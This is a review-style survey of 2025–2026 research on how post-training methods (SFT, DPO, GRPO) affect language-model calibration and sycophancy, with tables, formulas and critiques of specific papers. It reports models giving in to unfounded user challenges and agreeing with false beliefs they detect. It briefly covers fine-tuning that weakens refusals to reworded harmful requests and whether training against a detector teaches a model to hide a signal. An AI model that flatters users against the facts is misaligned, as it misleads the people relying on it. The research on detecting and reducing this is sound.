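In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the term "preference collapse" for a model favoring the chosen answer more strongly than people do. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not it is correct.

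The argument for SFT holds only if the training data represents the cases the model will be used on. If "yes" is right for 70% of the training questions but only 40% of the questions users ask, a model that fits the training data perfectly will be overconfident in "yes" by 30 percentage points. There must also be enough data. A model trained many times on the same question and answer can memorize them and give that answer a probability near 1, which matches the answer's frequency in the dataset but not the model's accuracy on new questions.

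### Seven tasks, three methods

Xie and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3 4B, a chat model whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. They trained separate copies with SFT, DPO and GRPO for 1,600 steps, using 5,000 examples from each of seven tasks. On the four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the model's label relative to the other labels. On maths and trivia, they derived it from the model's yes-or-no judgment of its own answer.

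| Qwen3 4B, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT did best on all three measures. ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, by 0.021. The paper's abstract says GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, but it would be more accurate to say they left most of its existing overconfidence in place. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. This would account for most of the drop in ECE under GRPO and about two-thirds of it under DPO.

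The difference is clearest in each model's least confident answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the SFT and DPO models each got 58.1% of their least confident tenth of answers right, but average confidence in those answers was 0.61 for the SFT model and 0.97 for the DPO model. On trivia questions without supporting documents, the DPO model's confidence was also too low for some answers. It was near zero for the least confident 40%, although between 14% and 27% of those answers were correct.

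This was a weak test of DPO because of how Xie and colleagues made the rejected answers. For maths and trivia, they used an empty string, which teaches the model to write something but not how right answers differ from wrong ones. For classification, they picked a wrong label at random, which will often be one the model would never have chosen. Preference pairs built from the model's own confident mistakes might have worked better. The DPO run also covered half as many prompts as SFT, because it used 16 pairs per step while SFT used 32 examples.

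But these flaws can't explain the whole effect. BoolQ has only one possible wrong label, so picking the wrong label at random makes no difference there, yet ECE was still 0.105 after DPO, compared with 0.013 after SFT. With $\beta$ at 0.05, as in this experiment, the formula above predicts extreme probabilities even from well-made pairs.

### Labels the model wrote itself

The SFT result also depended on where the training answers came from. For grade-school maths (GSM8K), Xie and colleagues sampled several solutions from Qwen3 4B and kept the first one with the right final answer. For trivia, they sampled until a response contained an accepted answer. Training on the model's own solutions raised maths accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's solutions lowered it to 83.1%. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to SFT having to overwrite the model's reasoning style with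 the dataset's.

They also trained the model to judge whether an answer was correct, using its own right and wrong solutions. This helps meet the condition that training data be representative, because the model learns to recognize the kinds of mistakes it makes. Another model's mistakes would have been less useful, since a question that is hard for one model may be easy for another. The approach requires a way to check answers, so it suits maths and trivia better than advice or essays.

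### Before and after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares pre-trained models with their finished chat versions. Across five pairs of models and about 22,000 factual questions, the chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of confident errors rose from 38 to 596, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262. Accuracy also fell by about 10 points, which could explain part of the rise in ECE.

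The chat format caused much of the increase in confident errors. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the chat models the same bare prompts as the pre-trained ones, 49% to 85% of the additional confident errors disappeared. They still attribute most of the effect to the trained weights. One possible reason for the increase is that chat models tend to answer in full sentences, and the predictable words in those sentences raise the average probability.

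The finished models had been through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Huang and colleagues also followed a Llama 3.1 8B model through the stages of training. They report that SFT narrowed the range of likely answers and that preference training then widened the top answer's lead over the others, even when that answer was wrong. In a separate experiment on Mistral 7B, they limited how far DPO could widen this lead when the model was uncertain. This reduced confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary DPO and didn't lower scores on general reasoning tests. The result supports the view that letting DPO widen the lead without limit causes some of the overconfidence.

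Smaller results conflict. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that a model asked to check its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO, but only 44.7% or 46.3% afterwards, depending on the training data. The model may simply have become less inclined to flag anything. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), average ECE was slightly lower after DPO (0.101) than after SFT (0.112), but these figures depend on signals from verifier and judge models, so they may not reflect the trained model's own confidence.

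### Confidence after a chain of reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, also leaves models overconfident, though it uses no preference pairs. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of either common-sense questions or content moderation. They tested each model on the same kind of data and on a related dataset not used in its training. The figures below are averages over the three sizes and four tests.

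| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| SFT | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with a calibration term | 86.3% | 0.085 |

SFT cut ECE by about two-thirds, but its accuracy was nearly 3 points lower than GRPO's. However, the SFT models gave a label immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. The researchers used the probability of the label as the measure of confidence for both.

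For a model that reasons first, that probability may measure the wrong thing. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the original models, and at least 94% of the answers gave their label a probability above 0.99. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to the opposite label. The model switched labels in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The label repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability doesn't reflect any uncertainty about whether the reasoning is sound. Ordinary GRPO can't correct this by favoring well-calibrated answers, because the model produces almost none.

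Their calibration term acts directly on the label's probability, pushing it towards 1 when the answer is right and towards an even split among the options when the answer is wrong. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this reduced ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test, by up to 0.084. Accuracy changed little on average, though the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points on one of the common-sense tests.

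*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports a similar improvement from adding calibration to the reward. On questions that require combining several facts, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.38 and an accuracy of 61.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with 0.09 and 61.3% with the new reward. On other datasets, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.20 and accuracy from 50.8% to 49.3%.

The same problem with reasoning may explain why SFT doesn't always produce good calibration. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (*CATTO*, 2026) applied SFT to Qwen3 4B, using only DeepSeek-R1 reasoning that reached the right label. They then applied DPO, with and without a calibration term. The table averages their results over five datasets, first for models trained and tested on the same dataset, then for models trained on one dataset and tested on another.

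| Qwen3 4B | Same dataset: accuracy | Same dataset: ECE | Different dataset: accuracy | Different dataset: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2% | 0.251 | 28.0% | 0.258 |
| SFT, then DPO | 70.0% | 0.250 | 32.1% | 0.279 |
| SFT, then DPO with CATTO | 70.5% | 0.212 | 32.4% | 0.222 |

On the same dataset, DPO left average ECE unchanged because the model was already poorly calibrated after SFT. In the SFT examples, the label always followed from the reasoning before it, so a model that matches this pattern should be almost certain of its label once it has finished reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong. SFT had probably calibrated the model to predict which label comes next in the text, rather than which label is correct.

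CATTO lowered ECE on every dataset, by 0.022 to 0.076 compared with DPO when training and test data came from the same dataset. The accompanying changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3.2. But the reason Parikh and colleagues give for this seems to be wrong. For a token that is correct with probability $z$ and has confidence $c$, their term is based on

$$z(1-c) + (1-z)\,c$$

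If $z$ is 0.7, this equals 0.42 at the calibrated confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a confidence of 1, so minimizing it favors certainty. But the term reduces confidence when a token is more likely to be wrong than right, which may explain the improvement.

### A count that is hard to interpret

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), the largest study of how SFT affects confidence, covers six models, three tasks and twelve ways to measure confidence. It evaluates how well confidence ranks answers by quality, much as AUROC does. SFT made the ranking worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104, which the paper presents as evidence that SFT's effect is unpredictable.

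That even split may be an artefact. Some of the twelve measures, such as entropy, are high when a model is unsure, so their sign must be reversed before they can measure confidence. In the paper's results, average token probability and average token entropy change by almost exactly opposite amounts, such as +0.626 and −0.638 for one model on reading questions. This would happen if nobody had reversed the sign, and about half the results would then count as worse whatever SFT did. The ranking by token probability alone improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five failures were on grade-school maths.

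The same study also found that the average token probability rose for most answers as SFT continued, including many that had become worse. This finding doesn't depend on the sign. Long training can thus make a model overconfident even with an SFT loss, as one would expect from memorization.

### Restoring calibration after DPO

If SFT on representative data calibrates a model, a developer can apply it after preference training. Xiao and colleagues did this with four chat models, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, medicine and science. They computed the SFT loss only on the letter of the right answer. They compared the result with temperature scaling, which divides a model's token scores by one constant to make its probabilities less extreme.

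| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE after SFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

SFT lowered ECE by about two-thirds or more and raised accuracy slightly. ECE also fell for every model on a science test that wasn't in the training data, though temperature scaling did about as well or better for two of them. The recalibrated models mostly kept the benefits of preference training, winning between 46% and 62% of comparisons with the originals when GPT-4 was the judge.

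Xiao and colleagues classify Vicuna as a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they describe its training only as fine-tuning on about 125,000 shared conversations. If that description is complete, Vicuna's overconfidence came from imitation.

A second version of their method also trained on the text of the questions and added a penalty for calibration error. Accuracy on the test questions rose much further, to 83.4% for the Tulu model, but ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. Training for accuracy alone gave about 90% accuracy and poor calibration, while training on the penalty alone gave almost perfect calibration and 25% accuracy, the same as guessing. On the separate science test, the two versions were about equally accurate.

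Preference training can also target confidence directly. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes DPO pairs in which both answers make the same claims but state different levels of confidence. The chosen answer is less confident about false claims and more confident about true ones, so training doesn't always reward more caution. Because the two answers in each pair are so similar, training on them could still cause likelihood displacement.

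### Answers that are too uniform or too varied

A model's probabilities can also fail to match how much people's answers vary. If 70% of a group answers yes to a yes-or-no survey question, two members picked at random agree 58% of the time. If a model answers yes 95% of the time, two of its answers match about 90% of the time, so its answers vary less than the group's.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measured this chance of agreement for four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using questions from three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models agreed with themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people agreed with each other. SFT on more than about 3,000 examples of human answers brought the typical ratio within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. SFT also moved all four models closer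 to the human level on programming problems, where two had started with solutions that were too similar and two with solutions that were too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the model's chance of agreement and the population's is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the population's distribution to the model's. For instance, a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. SFT on representative data reduces this divergence, so it must eventually correct the variety of the answers too. But correcting the variety doesn't guarantee the right distribution, since a model that says yes 30% of the time has the same chance of agreement as one that says yes 70% of the time.

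Fine-tuning on a small dataset could make a model's answers too uniform, even if the examples are a fair sample. Qwen3.5 2B's answers were about as uniform as people's at the start, but early in fine-tuning on one survey they became 2.2 times as uniform before recovering. A developer with only a few hundred examples might stop training the model when its answers are most uniform.

### Which decisions use the number?

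Numerical confidence matters when a program compares it with a threshold. The program might send doubtful answers to a human reviewer, pass hard questions to a larger model or pick the best of several answers. Xie and colleagues tested another such program, which looks up documents only when confidence in the first answer is low. With the original Qwen3 4B, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search from 25% to only 31%, because nearly all confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system searched for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from searching every time.

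For these uses, a developer who applies DPO should measure ECE and AUROC afterwards and may need to recalibrate the model. A high ECE alone is fairly easy to fix, often with temperature scaling, but a low AUROC is harder because making every probability less extreme does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Other decisions depend on what the model writes, such as whether it refuses a request, accepts a user's correction or gives practical help to someone in distress. No program uses a probability before the user sees the reply, so the relevant measures are the two error rates. The same decision can fall into either group, depending on how developers build the system. If a separate classifier labels requests safe or unsafe, as in Yaldiz and colleagues' moderation tests, its confidence can determine which requests go to a human. If the chat model decides whether to refuse, how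 often it refuses harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes matters more than its ECE.

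## Can preference pairs teach sycophancy that no single pair shows?

Searching preference data for chosen replies that back down from correct answers may not reveal whether the data will teach a chatbot to do so. Blank, Ying and colleagues report such a case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 involve a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 chosen replies wrongly gives in. DPO on the full set still made the model abandon correct answers much more often.

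### Challenges that name no answer

In their test, the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU and the user then responds with one of 11 fixed objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." In some, the user appeals to an expert, a textbook, research or majority opinion, but the user never explains what is wrong with the answer or suggests another one. The sycophancy rate is the share of conversations in which the model switches from the right answer to a wrong one. Blank and colleagues used the same 1,000 questions with every objection, all of which the 49 models in the study got right at first. Some of those models are weak, so the questions are fairly easy.

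Olmo 3 gave in 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement-learning stage. Every first answer in the test is right, so the test doesn't measure how often the model sticks to a wrong one.

About half of the pairs follow the delta learning recipe, in which the preferred answer always comes from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those written by a pool of models. When the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint on each half separately, the sycophancy rate rose to 38.1% with the delta learning pairs (35% in the paper's main text) and to 21.1% with the pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

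### The difference between two teachers

The two Qwen3 models, or teachers, behave very differently in this test. The larger one gives in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. If the chosen answer always comes from teacher $C$ and the rejected one from teacher $R$, the reward that best explains the preferences is $\ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$, which measures how much more likely $C$ is than $R$ to write answer $y$. Blank and colleagues approximated this with the teachers' sycophancy rates, $s_C$ and $s_R$:

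$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

The log-ratio is zero for equally sycophantic teachers and about 3.1 for the original pair. To test it, the researchers trained 15 models on the same prompts, with answers from different pairs of teachers drawn from nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. The table shows three pairs of teachers, each in both orders.

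| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Log-ratio | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |

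Swapping the chosen and rejected answers of the original pair nearly eliminated sycophancy, but it isn't a practical remedy because the model learned to write like a much weaker one. Its MMLU accuracy was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the original order, partly because long answers ran past the length limit.

The OLMo 2 rows also support the log-ratio. In that family the smaller model is more sycophantic, and preferring its answers produced the more sycophantic student. But the last two rows contradict it. Preferring answers from the slightly less sycophantic 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model almost doubled Olmo 3's rate, and preferring the other model's answers halved it. Much of the overall fit comes from the six pairs that include Qwen3 0.6B, which almost never gives in. For the other ten pairs in the paper, the log-ratio explains only about 20% of the variation. The log-ratio therefore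 seems to predict large effects well and small ones poorly, and some other difference between larger and smaller models may also matter.

With the original pair, the trained model gave in almost three times as often as its more sycophantic teacher. DPO also overshot in the experiment with bold headings, where the model wrote far more of them than any training answer contained.

Other contrastive losses also increased sycophancy. The researchers trained the SFT checkpoint on the full preference data with six of them (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO), and the rate rose to between 32.4% and 44.5%. The figures for one version of APO and for IPO are unreliable because those models gave no readable answer to the challenge 49% and 27% of the time, respectively. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised sycophancy less, to 21.3%. That increase was less than half of DPO's, even with a learning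 rate five times as high.

### Why removing suspicious pairs didn't work

If a few bad pairs had caused the increase, removing them should have reversed it. Blank and colleagues measured how the model's internal activations in the test conversations changed between SFT and DPO, then looked for pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction. Removing as many as 60,000 of these pairs barely reduced sycophancy. In earlier work on a different unwanted behaviour, removing 30,000 pairs found with the same method had reduced that behaviour by 63%.

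They also scored each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With Olmo 3's usual training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones. Removing the highest-scoring pairs from the dataset didn't reduce sycophancy either.

A dataset can carry a strong signal towards sycophancy that is almost invisible in any one pair. Suppose each pair pushes the model towards sycophancy by 0.02 units on average, with random variation of about one unit. Only about 51% of pairs would then push towards sycophancy, so inspecting a single pair would reveal almost nothing. Over 75,000 pairs, the average push adds up to 1,500 units, while the random variation mostly cancels, leaving about 270 units.

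The results for random subsets are also consistent with a diffuse signal. Sycophancy was 14.3% after training on 10,000 delta learning pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 31.1% after 75,000, which is close to the official DPO model's figure. A developer could therefore discard most of the data at random and still get about the full effect. Failed filters are weaker evidence, because they may partly reflect poor scores. A filter that accurately measured how much each pair pushes the model toward sycophancy could remove the pairs that push hardest, even if the signal were spread across the whole dataset.

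### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They followed Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B through every training stage and argue that sycophancy is largely in place before preference training begins. They used three tests:

- SycEval asks maths and medical questions and then objects to the answers. Each objection names a wrong answer as the correct one, and the stronger versions add a claim of expertise, an argument or an invented citation. The score is the share of right answers that the model abandons. In half of the trials, the misleading claim comes before the question.
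- The opinion test has users describe themselves and their views, then ask the model for its own. The score is the share of replies that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT covers requests for personal advice. It measures how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

Three models and three tests give nine comparisons. In each, the SFT model scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

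### Do the two papers conflict?

The papers share two models, so we can compare their results directly. The first two rows below come from Blank and colleagues, who also tried six challenges that name a wrong option. The rest come from Yang and colleagues. Each cell shows the rate after SFT and then after preference training. A higher rate means more sycophancy.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B | SmolLM3 3B |
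|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge that names no answer | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% | – |
| Challenge that names a wrong option | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% | – |
| SycEval | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% | 53.4% → 48.0% |
| Opinions | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% | 76.6% → 74.2% |

The two papers mostly agree about the direction of the changes. Three of the four increases that Yang and colleagues found are in Olmo 3, the model in which Blank and colleagues found the large rise. For Tülu 3, both papers report that DPO made the model less likely to abandon a right answer.

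The two papers report different-sized changes in Olmo 3, probably in large part because they word the challenge differently. When the user names a wrong option, Olmo 3 already gives in almost every time after SFT, so DPO can hardly make it worse. SycEval's objections also name an answer, but its rate of 60.5% after SFT left room for a larger rise, so a ceiling can't be the full explanation. Still, both sets of results suggest that DPO has little effect on how Olmo 3 responds to a specific wrong answer. The sharp rise that Blank and colleagues found is limited to objections that offer no alternative.

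The fourth increase is in how often Tülu 3 sides with users' opinions. The same DPO stage also made the model firmer about facts, so no single sycophancy score could describe both changes.

In their most convincing experiment on Tülu 3, Blank and colleagues kept its DPO prompts but replaced the answers. DPO lowered sycophancy to 7.0% with the original answers, which GPT-4o had ranked, but raised it to 27.0% with answers from the two Qwen3 teachers. Whether preference training raises or lowers sycophancy can therefore depend on who wrote the answers.

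SmolLM3 may be a counterexample. According to Lambert, its preference pairs also came from a large and a very small Qwen3 model, and its developers trained it with APO, one of the losses that had made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. But preference training didn't raise its score on any of the three tests. Neither paper tested it with challenges that don't name an answer, where the effect should appear.

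### What the 92% leaves out

Some of the sycophancy measured after SFT may come from pre-training, since the three pre-trained models already sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time on the opinion test. The 92% minimum comes from Tülu 3's opinion scores, and if only agreement above the neutral point of 50% counts, SFT accounts for 83% of the preference-trained model's sycophancy. Reinforcement learning can matter more than either stage. DPO raised Olmo 3's opinion score by only 2.2 points, and reinforcement learning then raised it from 81.8% to 93.5%.

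Some large changes don't show up in the averages. One part of ELEPHANT uses posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. On these posts, DPO raised the share of Olmo 3's replies that validated the writer's feelings from 74.0% to 87.6%, but lowered the share that accepted the writer's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%.

SycEval also records how often a model accepts a correction when its first answer was wrong, so it measures both errors. On maths questions, DPO lowered the rate at which Tülu 3 abandoned right answers from 27.6% to 23.0% and raised the rate at which it fixed wrong ones from 43.3% to 73.5%. That looks like better judgment, since a general increase in stubbornness would have lowered both rates. After DPO, Olmo 3 abandoned 53.5% of its right answers, up from 46.9%, and fixed 40.4% of its wrong ones, up from 38.1%. The latter difference is well within the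 margin of error. The two rates come from different questions, but the contrast between the models is large.

Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly training examples activate it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT data.

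This is weak evidence about DPO, which learns from the difference between two answers rather than their average level. In the paper's measurements, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three model families. It is also unclear whether the direction measures sycophancy in ordinary text. For Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset is made up of maths problems written around personas, such as one about a Mr. Johnson taking his children to the pool.

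### How biased feedback amplifies agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this would make a model more sycophantic. They study a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and assume that training reaches the exact solution of the reward objective with the KL penalty. If $p$ is the model's chance of agreeing with the user before training and $p'$ is its chance afterwards, then

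$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average over its correcting ones. If a model agrees 30% of the time, with $m_1 = 1.5$ and $m_0 = 1$, training raises its agreement rate to 39%. With the same averages, a model that starts at 1% only reaches 1.5%, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the model is nearly certain how to respond.

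When the KL penalty is strong, whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. That depends on the average log-odds that judges prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. The reward can favor correction even when judges prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose judges prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so correcting answers have the higher average reward.

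Shapira and colleagues then scored agreeing and correcting answers with public reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, agreeing answers got a higher average reward than correcting ones. They also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing among more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

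But biased judges can't explain the increase in Olmo 3, because no judge compared the answers in the delta learning pairs. The larger model's answer was always chosen. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate every pair for agreement with the user. When exactly one answer endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when exactly one endorsed a true belief. These pairs strongly favor the right judgment, but the model became worse at defending correct answers.

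The formula may still apply, since it doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. If the implicit reward is how much more likely the larger Qwen3 model is than the smaller one to write an answer, then giving in to a challenge has a high reward, because the larger model gives in much more often. This is true even if the preference data contains no challenges.

The theory also suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its original level. They didn't train a model with this penalty, and using it requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs. Penalizing all agreement would also discourage agreement with true beliefs, much like the one-sided training data that made models reject valid corrections.

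### Changing what the model learns from the pairs

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, followed up on the Olmo 3 result. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, again found very few openly sycophantic answers in the data, and more of them were rejected than chosen. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs with a better detector reduced sycophancy only slightly. They then left the data alone and changed the loss:

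$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z, v)^2\big]$$

In this formula, $z$ is the model's activation at one layer, $v$ is a direction associated with sycophancy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $\nu$ estimates how much the preference for the chosen answer depends on that direction. The version of $\nu$ that worked best combines how active the direction is with how strongly a small change along it would affect the preference. The model can still represent sycophancy internally, but the penalty discourages it from using that representation to tell chosen answers from rejected ones.

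With this penalty, sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B stayed close to its post-SFT level, and the model kept almost all of DPO's gains on six general benchmarks. The method also worked on OLMo 2 13B and Olmo 3 32B. Filtering the data and penalizing individual answers did little better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything. Two other formulas for estimating $\nu$ also failed.

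Training against an internal signal could teach the model to hide it, so Fel and colleagues checked whether sycophancy was still detectable. Their original direction became slightly less accurate (AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93), but a newly trained linear detector was still perfect. Like the original test, the behavioural test counts only right answers that the model abandons, so it doesn't measure whether the penalty also made the model slower to accept valid corrections.

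### Pairs with right and wrong users

A more direct approach is to write preference pairs about sycophancy itself. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, did this with 1,000 pairs based on TriviaQA. The pairs included both users who were right and users who were wrong, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to disagree.

DPO on these pairs cut the rate of agreeing with wrong users from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. DPO can also increase sycophancy. Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B whose further training included DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral.

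Pandey's other experiments suggest that the models often detect the user's mistake and agree anyway. In Gemma 2 2B, a small set of components in the attention layers responds both to false statements and to users with false beliefs. Disabling them raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% in a separate test but hardly changed the model's accuracy at judging facts (69% to 70%). After the anti-sycophancy DPO, a detector trained on sycophantic prompts recognized false statements about as well as before. DPO seems to have changed how the models act on a signal they already had. If so, 1,000 pairs may be enough because they don't have to teach the model which claims are true.

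In these tests, the user states a belief in the same message as the question, so the results may not apply when a user challenges an answer the model has already given. The reported rates also cover only cases where the user was wrong. The balanced pairs should keep the model agreeing with users who are right, but confirming that would require measuring how often it still does.

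## What do direct comparisons across model and data sizes show?

Many of the experiments described so far tested SFT or DPO alone, or changed the data along with the loss. For instance, OLMo 2's advice improved at a stage that introduced both a new loss and new answers. Seven papers from 2026 allow more direct comparisons, though each leaves something uncontrolled and their results don't all agree.

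### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison starts both methods from the same model and gives them the same prompts, chosen answers and tuning effort. This includes tuning the learning rate separately for each method, because a rate that suits SFT is often too high for DPO. A method that researchers tune carefully can beat one they run once, regardless of which loss is better.

The training budget is harder to equalize. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and every answer is 200 tokens long. SFT trains on 200,000 answer tokens, while DPO trains on 400,000 because each prompt has two answers. DPO therefore uses about twice as much computation if both methods get the same prompts, or trains on half as many prompts if both get the same number of tokens. Either choice is reasonable, but they can favor different methods.

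No experimental design can give DPO and SFT the same information, because DPO always trains on the rejected answers too. If those answers are unsafe, DPO has examples of what to avoid and SFT has none. A better result from DPO may then come from the extra examples rather than from its loss. Including ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) in the comparison is a partial check, because it uses both answers but keeps the SFT loss on the chosen one.

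### Six losses on harmless data

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Objective Matters* (2026). They trained five chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. None of these tasks requires harmful answers, so any weakening of the models' refusals would be a side effect, as in the forgetting experiments. All runs used LoRA with the same learning rate.

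Besides SFT and DPO, they tested four alternatives:

- ORPO, which they write as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$. It needs no reference model and closely resembles DPO with an added SFT term.
- KL-regularized training, which is SFT with a penalty for moving away from the original model.
- Conditional fine-tuning, which puts a label for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt.
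- Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for some undesirable behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to being asked for it.

The safety measure was how often the model gave a harmful answer to harmful requests reworded in five ways that tend to get around refusals. At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the six methods hardly differed. At 200,000 tokens and above, the paper's plots show the rate of harmful answers climbing fastest under SFT and DPO, more slowly under the other methods, and least under ORPO.

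The averages over all budgets are hard to reconcile with this. The table gives them for Llama 3.1 8B, and lower is safer.

| Method | Maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularized | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| Conditional | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
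| Inoculation | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |

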